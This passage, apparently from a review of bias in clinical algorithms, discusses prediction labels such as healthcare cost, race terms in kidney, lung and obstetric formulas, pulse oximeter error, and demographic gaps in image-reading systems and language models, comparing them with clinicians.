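| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The new model was better at finding sick patients and worse at finding expensive ones, though it still found many of them. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the care management programme is for. A hospital that only wanted to cut its spending might still prefer to predict cost, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management mostly works by preventing sudden deterioration and can increase spending on primary care.

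The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but trained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Changing what an algorithm predicts is much quicker than retraining thousands of clinicians, but this was a trial version, and the study did not follow patients to see whether more of them got help.

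The study also allows a limited comparison with doctors. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%. Doctors' involvement did very little to correct the score's bias, although enrolment also depended on administrative rules. The study could not show whom doctors would have chosen without the score.

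### Other labels that depend on past care

Cost is one example of a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of the one of interest. Cancer diagnoses are another, and Paulus and Kent discuss programs that learn from them to decide whom to screen. Doctors find more thyroid and breast cancers in affluent communities partly because they screen more there. A program trained on those diagnoses could recommend still more screening for the same communities, which would produce more diagnoses and strengthen the pattern in later data.

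Their other, more serious example is that some intensive-care programs predict death, and doctors may use the prediction when deciding whether further treatment is futile. If certain patients tend to go to hospitals that give poorer care or stop treatment sooner, more of them will die, and a program may then predict that similar patients have little chance of survival. Doctors elsewhere might withdraw treatment from such patients earlier, and the patients' deaths would seem to confirm the prediction.

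Even a label that sounds purely medical can involve such choices. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can define sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by billing codes, surveillance criteria, doctors' notes or the treatment given. Each definition yields a different program. If doctors are slower to recognise sepsis in one group, a label taken from their notes or treatment will record some patients in that group as not having sepsis when they do. A label based on vital signs and laboratory results should depend less on doctors' judgement, but it would still miss patients for whom nobody ordered the tests.

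### Learning from patients instead of clinicians

A well-chosen label can also reveal something that clinicians have overlooked, as in a 2021 study of knee X-rays by some of the researchers who had examined the cost score. The study included 4,172 Americans who had osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. Black patients reported worse knee pain than other patients, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Radiologists' grades of the damage accounted for only 9% of that gap, which was still 9.7 points among patients with the same grade.

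The remaining pain may have come from outside the knee, for example from stress or isolation, or the grading system may miss some physical damage. Its developers worked decades earlier with white British patients and may not have seen every form of the disease.

The researchers trained a neural network to predict, from a knee X-ray, how much pain the patient had reported in that knee. If they had trained it to predict radiologists' grades instead, it would have learned to miss whatever the radiologists missed. On X-rays from 1,295 patients who were not in the training data, the network's predictions accounted for 43% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 9% for the grades. They also accounted for more of the gaps by income (32% against 16%) and education (30% against 8%).

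The network predicted pain better than the grades did even within each racial group, so it was not just recognising patients' race from the X-rays and guessing that Black patients had more pain. Training on a variety of patients also helped. Networks trained on a mixed group explained, on average, 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, while one trained on the same number of X-rays, none from Black patients, explained 2.3 times as much.

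These findings could affect who gets a knee replacement, because surgeons operate more often on patients whose X-rays look worse. Under a simulated rule that required both severe pain and severe damage, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified for surgery with the radiologists' grades and 22% with the network's. The researchers did not observe any surgeons using the network, and they could not tell which features of the knee it had detected. Its predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grades, so it is much better at explaining the average difference between groups than at predicting a particular patient's pain.

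Software can also expose clinicians' errors in deciding whom to test. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) used a model to estimate how likely emergency patients were to be having a heart attack, then compared its estimates with physicians' decisions to test. Physicians tested many patients at low predicted risk, who gained little from it. They also failed to test many patients at high predicted risk, some of whom later had serious heart problems or died. These outcomes suggest that physicians weren't usually skipping the test because they had seen something reassuring that the record leaves out. If they had been, the untested patients should have stayed well.

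Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that physicians used too simple a picture of risk and gave too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. Their main finding concerns errors across all patients, so it doesn't show that physicians discriminate or that a program would be fairer. But developers should hesitate to use "the doctor ordered a test" as a label, because a program that predicted those orders perfectly would repeat the physicians' mistakes.

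### The race term in the kidney formula

The cost score was racially biased even though it did not use race. Other formulas include race as an input, and the most consequential of them is used to estimate how well the kidneys work. Measuring kidney function directly takes hours, so laboratories usually measure the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove. A formula then combines the creatinine level with the patient's age and sex to give an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is roughly the millilitres of blood that the kidneys filter each minute. A lower eGFR indicates worse kidney function.

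According to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, two widely used versions of the formula, the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease equation and the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, included a term for Black patients. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) reports that the term raised a Black patient's result by about 16%. Black Americans had higher creatinine levels on average, and the formula's supporters attributed this to greater muscle mass. If they were right, the formula without the term would make healthy Black patients look ill.

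The adjustment mattered most near an eGFR of 20, because American patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR falls to that level. If a white patient and a Black patient of the same age and sex had the same creatinine level, and it gave an unadjusted eGFR of 18, the white patient could start accumulating time immediately. The Black patient's result would be multiplied by 1.16, giving 21, so that patient would have to wait until the unadjusted figure fell to about 17.

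Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, tested the race term on 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. For 311 of them with moderately to severely reduced kidney function, they compared the estimates with direct measurements, made by injecting a tracer and timing how fast the kidneys removed it. On average, the formula overestimated kidney function by 3.1 points with the race term and underestimated it by 1.7 points without the term.

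The race term's effect on accuracy varied with patients' kidney function. Among patients whose measured function was between 20 and 25, close to the transplant threshold, the estimate was 5.1 points too high with the race term and 1.3 points too high without it, an error that chance could explain. But among patients with measured function between 40 and 45, the estimate was accurate on average with the race term and 5.9 points too low without it. The race term was therefore most harmful for the sickest patients in the comparison, and removing it could make some healthier patients look sicker than they were.

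Zelnick and colleagues then calculated when patients would have reached the transplant threshold with and without the race term. The estimated median time was 13.9 years after joining the study with the term and 12.0 years without it. During follow-up, 462 of 1,616 patients fell below the threshold of 20 with the term, and 589 would have done so without it. These figures describe eligibility, and some patients who became eligible would never have received a kidney.

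Leaving race out of a formula doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Zelnick and colleagues also tested an equation without a race term, based on cystatin C, a different substance in the blood. It overestimated these patients' kidney function by 5.6 points, more than the formula with the race term did, and would not have made them eligible sooner.

### Removing the term and repairing its effects

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the formula. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the task force spent ten months comparing 26 ways of estimating kidney function, and heard from patients, clinicians and trainees. One problem was how to apply a single "Black" category to people who identify as multiracial. Another was that doctors also use the estimates to set drug doses, so a change that helped patients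 get on the transplant waiting list might lead doctors to reduce or stop a medicine those patients needed.

Researchers released a new CKD-EPI equation without race in September 2021. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American transplant system, then banned race-based estimates from transplant decisions, effective 27 July 2022, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026). The rule at first covered only new registrations, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024). Black patients already on the list kept the later start dates that the old formula had given them, and waiting time affects who gets the next kidney.

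The network later allowed hospitals to correct those dates for Black patients who would have qualified earlier under a race-free formula. The correction requires an old creatinine result to show when the patient would have qualified. Patients who saw a doctor less often are presumably less likely to have one, so the correction may have done the least for those with the worst access to care.

The race term also cannot explain most of the inequality in transplants. *Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise* (2024) followed 98,561 patients after they joined the waiting list. Within five years, 75.9% of White patients had received a kidney, compared with 58.1% of Black patients, 58.1% of Hispanic patients and 56.4% of Asian patients. Hispanic and Asian patients had about the same chance as Black patients, even though the old formulas had no term for them. Earlier start dates should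 still help some Black patients.

### Lung tests and childbirth

Adjusting lung tests for race can similarly make a Black patient's low result look healthy. A spirometer measures how much air a patient can blow out, and doctors compare the result with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. The race adjustment lowers the expected amount for Black patients. *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies* traces this practice to the spirometer's spread in the 19th and early 20th centuries. Suppose a patient blows out 3 litres and the usual expected amount is 4 litres. That result is 75% of the expected amount and might lead to further tests. If the doctor expects 15% less from a Black patient, or 3.4 litres, the same result is 88% of the expected amount and looks healthy.

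Doctors were missing lung disease in Black patients, so a panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society decided in 2023 that doctors should not consider race when interpreting lung function tests (*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*). But surgeons use the same tests to judge whether a patient could cope after losing part of a lung. In an experiment by Bonner and colleagues (2023), surgeons were less likely to recommend the standard lung cancer operation for a Black patient when the results had no race adjustment, because the patient's lungs then looked weaker. Removing the adjustment could therefore help a Black patient get a diagnosis but make it harder for that patient to get surgery.

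A calculator used by obstetricians to estimate a woman's chance of giving birth vaginally after an earlier caesarean section gave Black and Hispanic women a lower chance than otherwise identical white women. A low estimate could lead a doctor or patient to choose another caesarean, which carries the risks of major surgery. The calculator's developers published a version without race and ethnicity in 2021. Abdelqader and colleagues report that race terms in kidney, lung and obstetric formulas have often disadvantaged Black patients, and that several specialties are now re-examining them.

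### When leaving race out makes predictions worse

Removing race from a risk formula can harm the patients the change is supposed to help. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) showed how this can happen with colorectal cancer. The study compared two formulas for the risk of developing the disease within ten years, using data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of whom were Black. Both formulas included age, sex, lifestyle, past screening and family history, and one also included race.

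The important input was family history. Having a close relative with colorectal cancer normally raises a person's risk, but the records seemed less reliable for Black participants. Only 5.9% of them reported a family history, compared with 8.4% of White participants, although Black participants developed the cancer slightly more often. They were also more likely to say they didn't know their family history. A "no" in the record may therefore mean that no relative had the disease, or that nobody told the patient about it.

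A known family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no measurable difference among Black participants. A formula without race has to use one figure for everyone, and this formula used an increase of about 26%, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. It also assigned the same risk to similar Black and White participants with no recorded family history, although the Black participants' odds were 38% higher. As a result, the formula underestimated risk for Black participants overall and overestimated it for White participants.

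Adding race let the formula use different figures for the two groups. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the Black share rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. If a health system used this score to decide whom to offer screening, more Black patients would get it. But the formula hardly got better at ranking patients by risk. Given one Black participant who later developed cancer and one who didn't, it assigned the higher risk to the one who developed cancer 61.1% of the time with race and 60.8% without it. Adding race mainly helped by making the predicted risks match the actual ones more closely.

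The difference remained after Zink and colleagues accounted for income, education and insurance, but they could not prove that poor records caused all of it. Khor and colleagues (2023) had already found a related problem in models that predict whether colorectal cancer will return after treatment. Models that ignored race and ethnicity made worse predictions for minority patients than for white ones.

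The kidney and cancer formulas both treat otherwise identical patients differently because of race, so someone who objects to any disparate treatment should reject both. Paulus and Kent, however, argue that including race in predictions they call non-polar can improve decisions for every group if it adds information that the other inputs lack. Cancer screening roughly fits this description, but placement on a transplant list does not.

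Accuracy also has to be checked against the right standard. When researchers compared the kidney formula's estimates with direct measurements, they found that the race term made the estimates less accurate near the transplant threshold. In the cancer study, the race term brought predictions closer to the number of people who actually fell ill. Zink and colleagues warn that a race adjustment may not help if the label itself is biased. If race had been added to the commercial score in the first example, the program could have learned that Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients and given them even lower scores.

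### Pulse oximeters and the models that use them

A formula with a sensible prediction target and no race term can still be biased by the instrument that supplies its data. A pulse oximeter clips on to a finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying by shining red and infrared light through the skin. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs these two kinds of light in different proportions from oxygen-poor blood, and the device converts the ratio into a percentage using measurements its manufacturer took from volunteers. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also affects how much light gets through. If the manufacturer tested mostly light-skinned people, the conversion will be less accurate for dark skin, and its errors will usually overstate the oxygen level.

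The result can be occult hypoxaemia, in which the oximeter gives a reassuring reading but an arterial blood sample shows dangerously low oxygen. Abdelqader and colleagues report that it is three times as common in Black patients as in White patients. Suppose that 1,000 patients in each group have a reassuring reading, but 40 of the White patients and 120 of the Black patients actually have low oxygen. A program that uses the reading to predict who will deteriorate would have misleading information about all 160, three quarters of whom are Black.

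Whether developers can detect this error depends on the label the program is trained to predict. If they define respiratory failure by the oximeter reading, the program will learn that these patients are healthy, and testing it against the same label won't reveal the mistake. If they use a later outcome, such as death or transfer to intensive care, the error becomes visible because Black patients will do worse than predicted. A model with a race term could then learn that a reading of 94% is less reassuring for a Black patient, much as the cancer formula learned to interpret family history differently. But race is a poor substitute for skin colour, so the model would adjust the reading for a light-skinned Black patient who didn't need it and not for a dark-skinned South Asian patient who did.

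A better oximeter would avoid that problem. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published nonbinding draft guidance recommending that manufacturers test medical oximeters on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones. Its 2013 guidance had accepted tests on as few as ten people, only two of whom needed to have dark skin. But better tests of new devices cannot correct the oximeters that hospitals already own or the readings stored in the records that developers use for training.

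The faulty reading also misleads clinicians, who see the same number. A nurse at the bedside may notice that a patient is confused or struggling to breathe and order a blood test despite the reassuring reading. A program can take those signs into account only if its data include them. A counterfactual audit would miss this bias too, since it leaves the oxygen reading unchanged.

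## Image-reading systems compared with radiologists and dermatologists

Researchers could trace the bias in the cost score and the kidney formula to a choice someone had made. Bias in image-reading systems is harder to trace because nobody chooses the features they use.

Developers train an image reader on labeled images, with labels such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". For chest X-rays, the labels usually come from software that searches radiologists' written reports. A neural network uses millions of adjustable weights to convert the brightness values in each image into a score between 0 and 1. A training program compares the score with the label, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many thousands of images. The developers then choose a threshold, and the system reports the disease when the score reaches it.

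Any pattern that reduces a network's error in training will affect its weights, including shortcuts, which predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease. Suppose staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, which produces slightly different images. The network can reduce its error by giving every bedside image a higher score. It will then tend to miss the disease in patients who walk in, and if one group walks in more often, that group will have more missed diagnoses. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, the researcher Unberath says that developers train models to predict as well as possible but cannot control what the models use to do it.

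### Recognising race from an X-ray

A patient's race could itself become a shortcut if medical images reveal it, though radiologists had generally assumed they don't. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms in several American collections. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random Black patient, for example, than to a random patient of another race. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, even at hospitals that had supplied none of the training images, and 0.81 on mammograms.

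Gichoya and colleagues could not find out how the networks predicted race from medical images. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Hiding the bones made little difference. In most cases the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. They could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Developers therefore can't easily stop an image reader from detecting race by removing part of the picture.

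The result may not hold for every kind of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos but did much worse on race. Their limited success with race seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

A model that can recognise race gives biased diagnoses only if its disease score also depends on race in a way that makes diagnosis worse for some patients. Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to find race, and a network trained to find pneumonia might not use the same features. They acknowledge that their study established no new disparities in accuracy, but they also write that AI models appear to use the ability to recognise race to produce different outcomes, which goes further than their experiments do. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026)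 measures how much demographic information a model's internal representation of an X-ray contains, and separately compares the underdiagnosis gap before and after erasing that information.

### CheXzero and the radiologists

Yang and colleagues made the most direct comparison with doctors, published as a preprint in 2024 and in *Science Advances* in March 2025. They mainly tested CheXzero, which was trained on a Boston hospital's X-rays and reports without any disease labels. To test for pneumonia, a user supplies the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and the program calculates which is closer to the image. Because no one labels the images, such a model might reproduce fewer labelling errors, though radiologists still wrote the reports used to train it.

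Three of the eight radiologists who had labelled the 666 test X-rays from Stanford served as the human comparison. CheXzero was about as accurate as these three, or better, with AUCs of 0.917 for a widened central chest (enlarged cardiomediastinum), 0.938 for fluid around the lungs and 0.919 for lung opacity.

But its underdiagnosis gaps were larger than the radiologists' for all three findings between women and men, between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40, between Black and white patients, and especially between Black women and white men. Yang and colleagues report similar results on 5,323 X-rays from Vietnam, though these had no information on race.

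On the much larger Boston collection, where there were no radiologists to compare with, CheXzero wrongly classified ill patients as healthy more often if they were female, young or Black. Among women, the rate differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. An older type of model, trained on labels, had larger gaps than CheXzero on the Boston images but generally smaller ones on images from elsewhere. CheXzero's training without labels therefore doesn't seem to be the whole cause of its gaps.

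Yang and colleagues also tested whether CheXzero's internal description of an image reveals the patient's sex, age and race. They took 480 Boston X-rays, balanced on all three, and trained a simple classifier on that description. It reached an AUC of 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. Three other radiologists, each with over ten years' experience, did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and hardly better than guessing on race. Unlike the classifier, they had not been trained for the task. Yang and colleagues suggest that this demographic information may drive the underdiagnosis gaps, but they did not show that it does.

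### How strong is the comparison?

The article doesn't report how many of the 666 images showed Black patients. If the share was the same as in the full Stanford collection, 5.4%, there were about 36 such images, perhaps 15 of them of Black women. If half of those 15 images showed the finding, one more miss would raise the underdiagnosis rate for Black women by about 13 percentage points. The images also came from only 500 examinations, so some patients appear more than once.

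The comparisons by sex and age draw on more data. If the test matches the collection's usual proportions, it would include about 270 images of women and about 90 of patients aged 18 to 40, and the Vietnamese images provide a second test. The comparisons with radiologists by race rely only on the few dozen Stanford images.

For the widened central chest, Yang and colleagues report p-values of about 10⁻⁹³ for race and 10⁻²⁰⁶ for Black women compared with white men. A few dozen patients can't provide evidence that strong. The p-values are probably this small because the test compared gaps calculated from bootstrap samples, which are drawn at random from the same images, with repeats, to estimate how much a result might vary. Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 such samples and used a rank-sum test, which checks whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another. The article doesn't state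 what the test compared, but CheXzero and the radiologists' average each have only one actual gap for each pair of groups, so the test would have had nothing to rank without the resampled gaps.

If the p-values come from comparing 1,000 resampled gaps for the model with 1,000 for the radiologists, they mostly reflect the number of samples. With 100 samples, the same data would give a p-value of about 10⁻²² instead of 10⁻²⁰⁶. The p-values would also imply that CheXzero's gap exceeded the radiologists' in about 90% of random pairs of samples when comparing Black women with white men, and in about 76% when comparing by race. A larger gap for the model would then be likely, but the evidence would fall short of the usual 95% standard. A test that resampled the same images for both the model and the radiologists might give a firmer answer.

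Some of the study's other margins also look too narrow. In a Spanish collection, CheXzero's underdiagnosis gap between women and men for multiple lung nodules was 24.1 percentage points, with a reported range of 22.5 to 26.0. Only 102 images showed that finding. If about half were of women, the usual margin of error would be more than ten points in either direction. For breathing tubes in the neck, the reported gap between young and old patients was 100 points, probably because one of the groups was tiny.

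Averaging the three radiologists also favours the humans. It hides biases that run in opposite directions and smooths out individual errors, while the model's result is that of a single reader. A patient normally gets one radiologist, so comparing CheXzero with each radiologist separately would have been fairer. Yang and colleagues noted in the preprint that radiologists can show biases of their own, but the published version omits this passage.

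### The effect of a shared threshold

CheXzero's threshold, which Yang and colleagues kept the same for every group, may matter most. Suppose a model gives all Black patients, ill and healthy, slightly lower scores than white patients. It could still rank the ill above the healthy equally well within each group, but a single threshold would miss illness more often in Black patients than in white patients and raise fewer false alarms about healthy Black patients.

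Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, built 117 chest X-ray classifiers on nine publicly available image models and compared racial groups within each of two American hospitals. No classifier had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital. But with the same threshold for every group, false alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 of the classifiers at one hospital, typically by 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 at the other, typically by 6. Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed disease.

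The pattern persisted when Lotfinia and colleagues trained image models on racially balanced data, and even when they used an untrained model with random weights. Racial shortcuts learned while training the image models are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though the final classifier could still have learned one from the labels. Lotfinia and colleagues also describe work by Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back. This fits the bedside example, since portable X-rays are usually taken from a different view.

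CheXzero's gaps could have the same cause, though it was not among these classifiers. If so, the model may read Black patients' X-rays as well as white patients' and still miss a larger share of their disease at the chosen threshold. Radiologists also have thresholds, but they can't write them down or change them by a known amount.

### Skin cancer on light and dark skin

Comparisons in dermatology are less favourable to the human experts. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, collected 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford clinics. A biopsy had established whether each lesion was cancer, so the correct diagnosis did not depend on anyone's reading of the photograph. They graded skin by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), and matched patients with dark skin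 (V–VI) to those with light skin (I–II) by diagnosis, age and sex as far as they could.

The study tested three programs: the December 2020 online version of ModelDerm; DeepDerm, a reconstruction of a well-known 2017 system; and a network trained on the public HAM 10000 collection. Three dermatologists judged the same photographs without a time limit, and their majority vote counted as the human answer.

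| | Cancers caught, light skin | Cancers caught, dark skin | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 41% | 12% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 69% | 23% | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 network | 2% | 6% | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Three dermatologists | 84% | 40% | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The dermatologists' detection rates shown here come from the preprint's table. Its text gives them as 72% and 59%, but only the table's figures are consistent with the p-value the preprint reports.

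The dermatologists' underdiagnosis gap was 44 percentage points, about the same as DeepDerm's 46 and larger than ModelDerm's 29, so by that measure they were no fairer than the software. But they caught more cancers on dark skin than any of the programs, so a patient with dark skin would have been better off with them. The HAM 10000 network had almost no gap because it missed nearly every cancer, which shows that a study reporting only the gap between groups can make a useless system look fair.

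Rare diseases explain part of the difference. Of the 48 cancers on dark skin, 32 were uncommon types, compared with 7 of the 49 on light skin, so the two groups were not closely matched. When Daneshjou and colleagues left out uncommon diseases, the dermatologists' AUC was 0.80 on light skin and 0.81 on dark skin, and ModelDerm's gap also disappeared. The other two programs still did worse on dark skin. The dermatologists still caught a smaller share of the cancers on dark skin (62%, compared with 93% on light skin), but only 16 cancers on dark skin remained. The dermatologists may have needed stronger evidence before calling a lesion on dark skin malignant.

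The dermatologists saw only photographs and couldn't touch the lesion or ask how long it had been there. Daneshjou and colleagues say the results don't describe dermatologists' performance in general. They were more concerned that developers often use dermatologists' readings of photographs as training labels. A program trained on these three dermatologists' readings would learn to miss cancers on dark skin.

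The two programs also tended to fail on the same patients. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) reanalysed the answers of ModelDerm, DeepDerm and two of the dermatologists. On dark skin, both programs were wrong about the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than if their errors had been unrelated. On light skin, they shared errors 1.5 points less often than if the errors had been unrelated. The dermatologists shared errors even more than the programs did, but about equally for all skin tones. A second opinion from another program may therefore help patients with dark skin least.

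### Retraining on varied images

Daneshjou and colleagues then continued training DeepDerm and the HAM 10000 network on 60% of the Stanford photographs, and tested them on photographs they had held back. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM 10000 network's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. Both did better on dark skin than the dermatologists, whose AUC was 0.62. Three training methods meant to make models fairer had failed to close DeepDerm's gap when the researchers used only its original images, so the varied Stanford photographs seem to have closed it.

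This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the programs would do as well at another hospital. They were retrained on photographs from the same clinics that supplied the test, an advantage the dermatologists didn't have. Each test also included only about ten cancers on dark skin, although the researchers repeated the process with 20 random splits.

Later studies support a difference by skin tone, but researchers disagree about how much it matters. The review *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled earlier studies and found an AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, argue that unfamiliar diseases are the larger problem. They took a model trained on skin cancers and tested it on images mostly of other conditions, such as eczema and infections. Its average accuracy across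 categories fell from 0.62 to 0.21, where guessing would give about 0.14. On the Stanford photographs, the accuracy of four models differed between skin tones by 0.10 to 0.18, and the cancer-trained model did worst on the lightest skin.

These figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different tasks, and Kunwor and colleagues had only 55 to 77 test images per skin-tone group. But their explanation fits the uncommon cancers in the Stanford data. If it is right, adding photographs of dark skin that show only common cancers will not fully fix the problem. The Fitzpatrick scale also adds uncertainty because it describes how skin reacts to sunlight, not its colour.

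### Larger gaps by age

Several recent audits find larger gaps by age than by race, though race has received most of the attention. *A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models* (2026) tested MedImageInsight, MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP on CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The models missed 63% to 80% of cases in patients aged 18 to 40, compared with 31% to 41% in those aged 75 to 90. The gaps by race and sex were smaller. Changing the threshold for flagging a scan would not be enough to fix the age gap, because two of the models had an AUC of 0.508 for younger patients, almost the same as guessing. Retraining to remove information about age cut MedImageInsight's gap from 33 points to 7 with little loss of accuracy, though such corrections can fail at new hospitals.

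Image-reading systems may perform worse on young patients partly because young people are less often ill. A network can reduce its training error by giving their images lower disease scores, but it will then miss more of those who have the disease. Young patients can also be scarce in the training data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found worse results for younger and older patients, the groups with the fewest images, and better results for men than for women.

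Faulty labels account for some of the gap. For *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI* (2025), Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues trained chest X-ray classifiers on 243,331 images, using labels that either fixed rules or an LLM had extracted from radiologists' reports. Switching from the rule-based labels to the LLM's reduced the underdiagnosis gap between Black and white patients from 7.1 to 5.4 percentage points in a conventional model, and reduced the age gaps in the models they tested by 35% to 46%. The newer foundation models, which learn from large image collections before training for a particular task, had racial gaps about as large as the conventional model's.

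Rare findings are hard to detect in every patient group. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham and Nguyen (2026) reduced the share of rare findings that a chest X-ray model missed from 87% to 74% by choosing better thresholds. The new thresholds also improved results for the worst-served groups by sex, age, race and insurance, but the model still missed most rare findings.

These audits did not include radiologists reading the same images, so they can't show whether doctors miss as many blood clots in young adults as the systems do. Doctors also know that clots are rarer at that age, and may be slow to suspect one.

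General-purpose LLMs can now also interpret medical images. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published radiology cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. With a basic prompt, accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons. When the models were told to reason step by step, accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, although overall accuracy was about the same. The models received the patient's race and sex in words and did not have to infer them from the image.

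## How language models respond to a patient's identity

Developers first train an LLM to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, including textbooks, medical research, news, fiction and online arguments. The model learns which words tend to appear together. Some of these associations are medically sound, such as the link between sickle cell disease and African ancestry. Others are stereotypes or come from the way clinicians have written about certain patients. The training doesn't separate the two kinds, so the word "woman" or "homeless" in a case can change the model's recommendation whether or not the change is medically justified.

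*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested whether a patient's stated age and sex changed the recommendations of three models. The invented patient always had a persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances. The three models each answered every version 30 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the emergency room in 96.7% of its answers about young men and 6.7% of those about young women. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 66.7% and 6.7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 23.3% and 0%. At age 65, the difference between men and women disappeared in all three models.

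The models tended to diagnose the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain that mostly affects women of childbearing age, while for men they kept a tumour or other growth among the possibilities. Symptoms alone can't rule out a tumour in either group, so the women's diagnosis, though a reasonable first guess, doesn't justify giving them a lower priority. Wong tested only one set of symptoms, so the result shows that current models can make this mistake but not how often they do.

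After the first stage, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers, which discourages openly prejudiced replies. Young and Matthews suggest that this may also teach a model to answer carefully when the prompt states a patient's race, while a name or a dialect could still trigger associations learned in the first stage. They did not test this explanation, though they cite research in which models made racist decisions about people based on their dialect alone.

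### Early tests

Q-Pain, a public set of 55 written pain cases released in 2021, has blanks for the patient's race and sex. When the blanks were filled with different races and sexes, GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed statistically significant differences in treatment between groups such as Black women and white men. Neither model had gone through the later stage of training, so the result shows that a model can pick up the disparity from its training text alone.

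By 2023 commercial chatbots had that training and still made mistakes about race. According to Young and Matthews, Omiye and colleagues gave four chatbots nine questions about race-based medical misconceptions, asking each question five times. Every model repeated some debunked ideas, and the answers changed between attempts. In 2024 Zack and colleagues reported that GPT-4 produced stereotyped patients when asked to write typical cases. The 2025 review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* describes another study in which GPT-3.5-turbo predicted death for 56.5% of White patients and 62.3% of Black patients. A hospital choosing a model today would not choose any of the models in these studies.

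### Emergency cases with many identities

The largest audit, the preprint *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), covers homelessness, income and sexual orientation as well as race. It used 500 emergency cases that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, and two physicians checked 200 of them. Each case had 24 versions, 23 of which stated an identity for the patient. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B, answered four questions about each version: whether the case was urgent, which tests to order, where to treat the patient and whether to arrange a mental health assessment.

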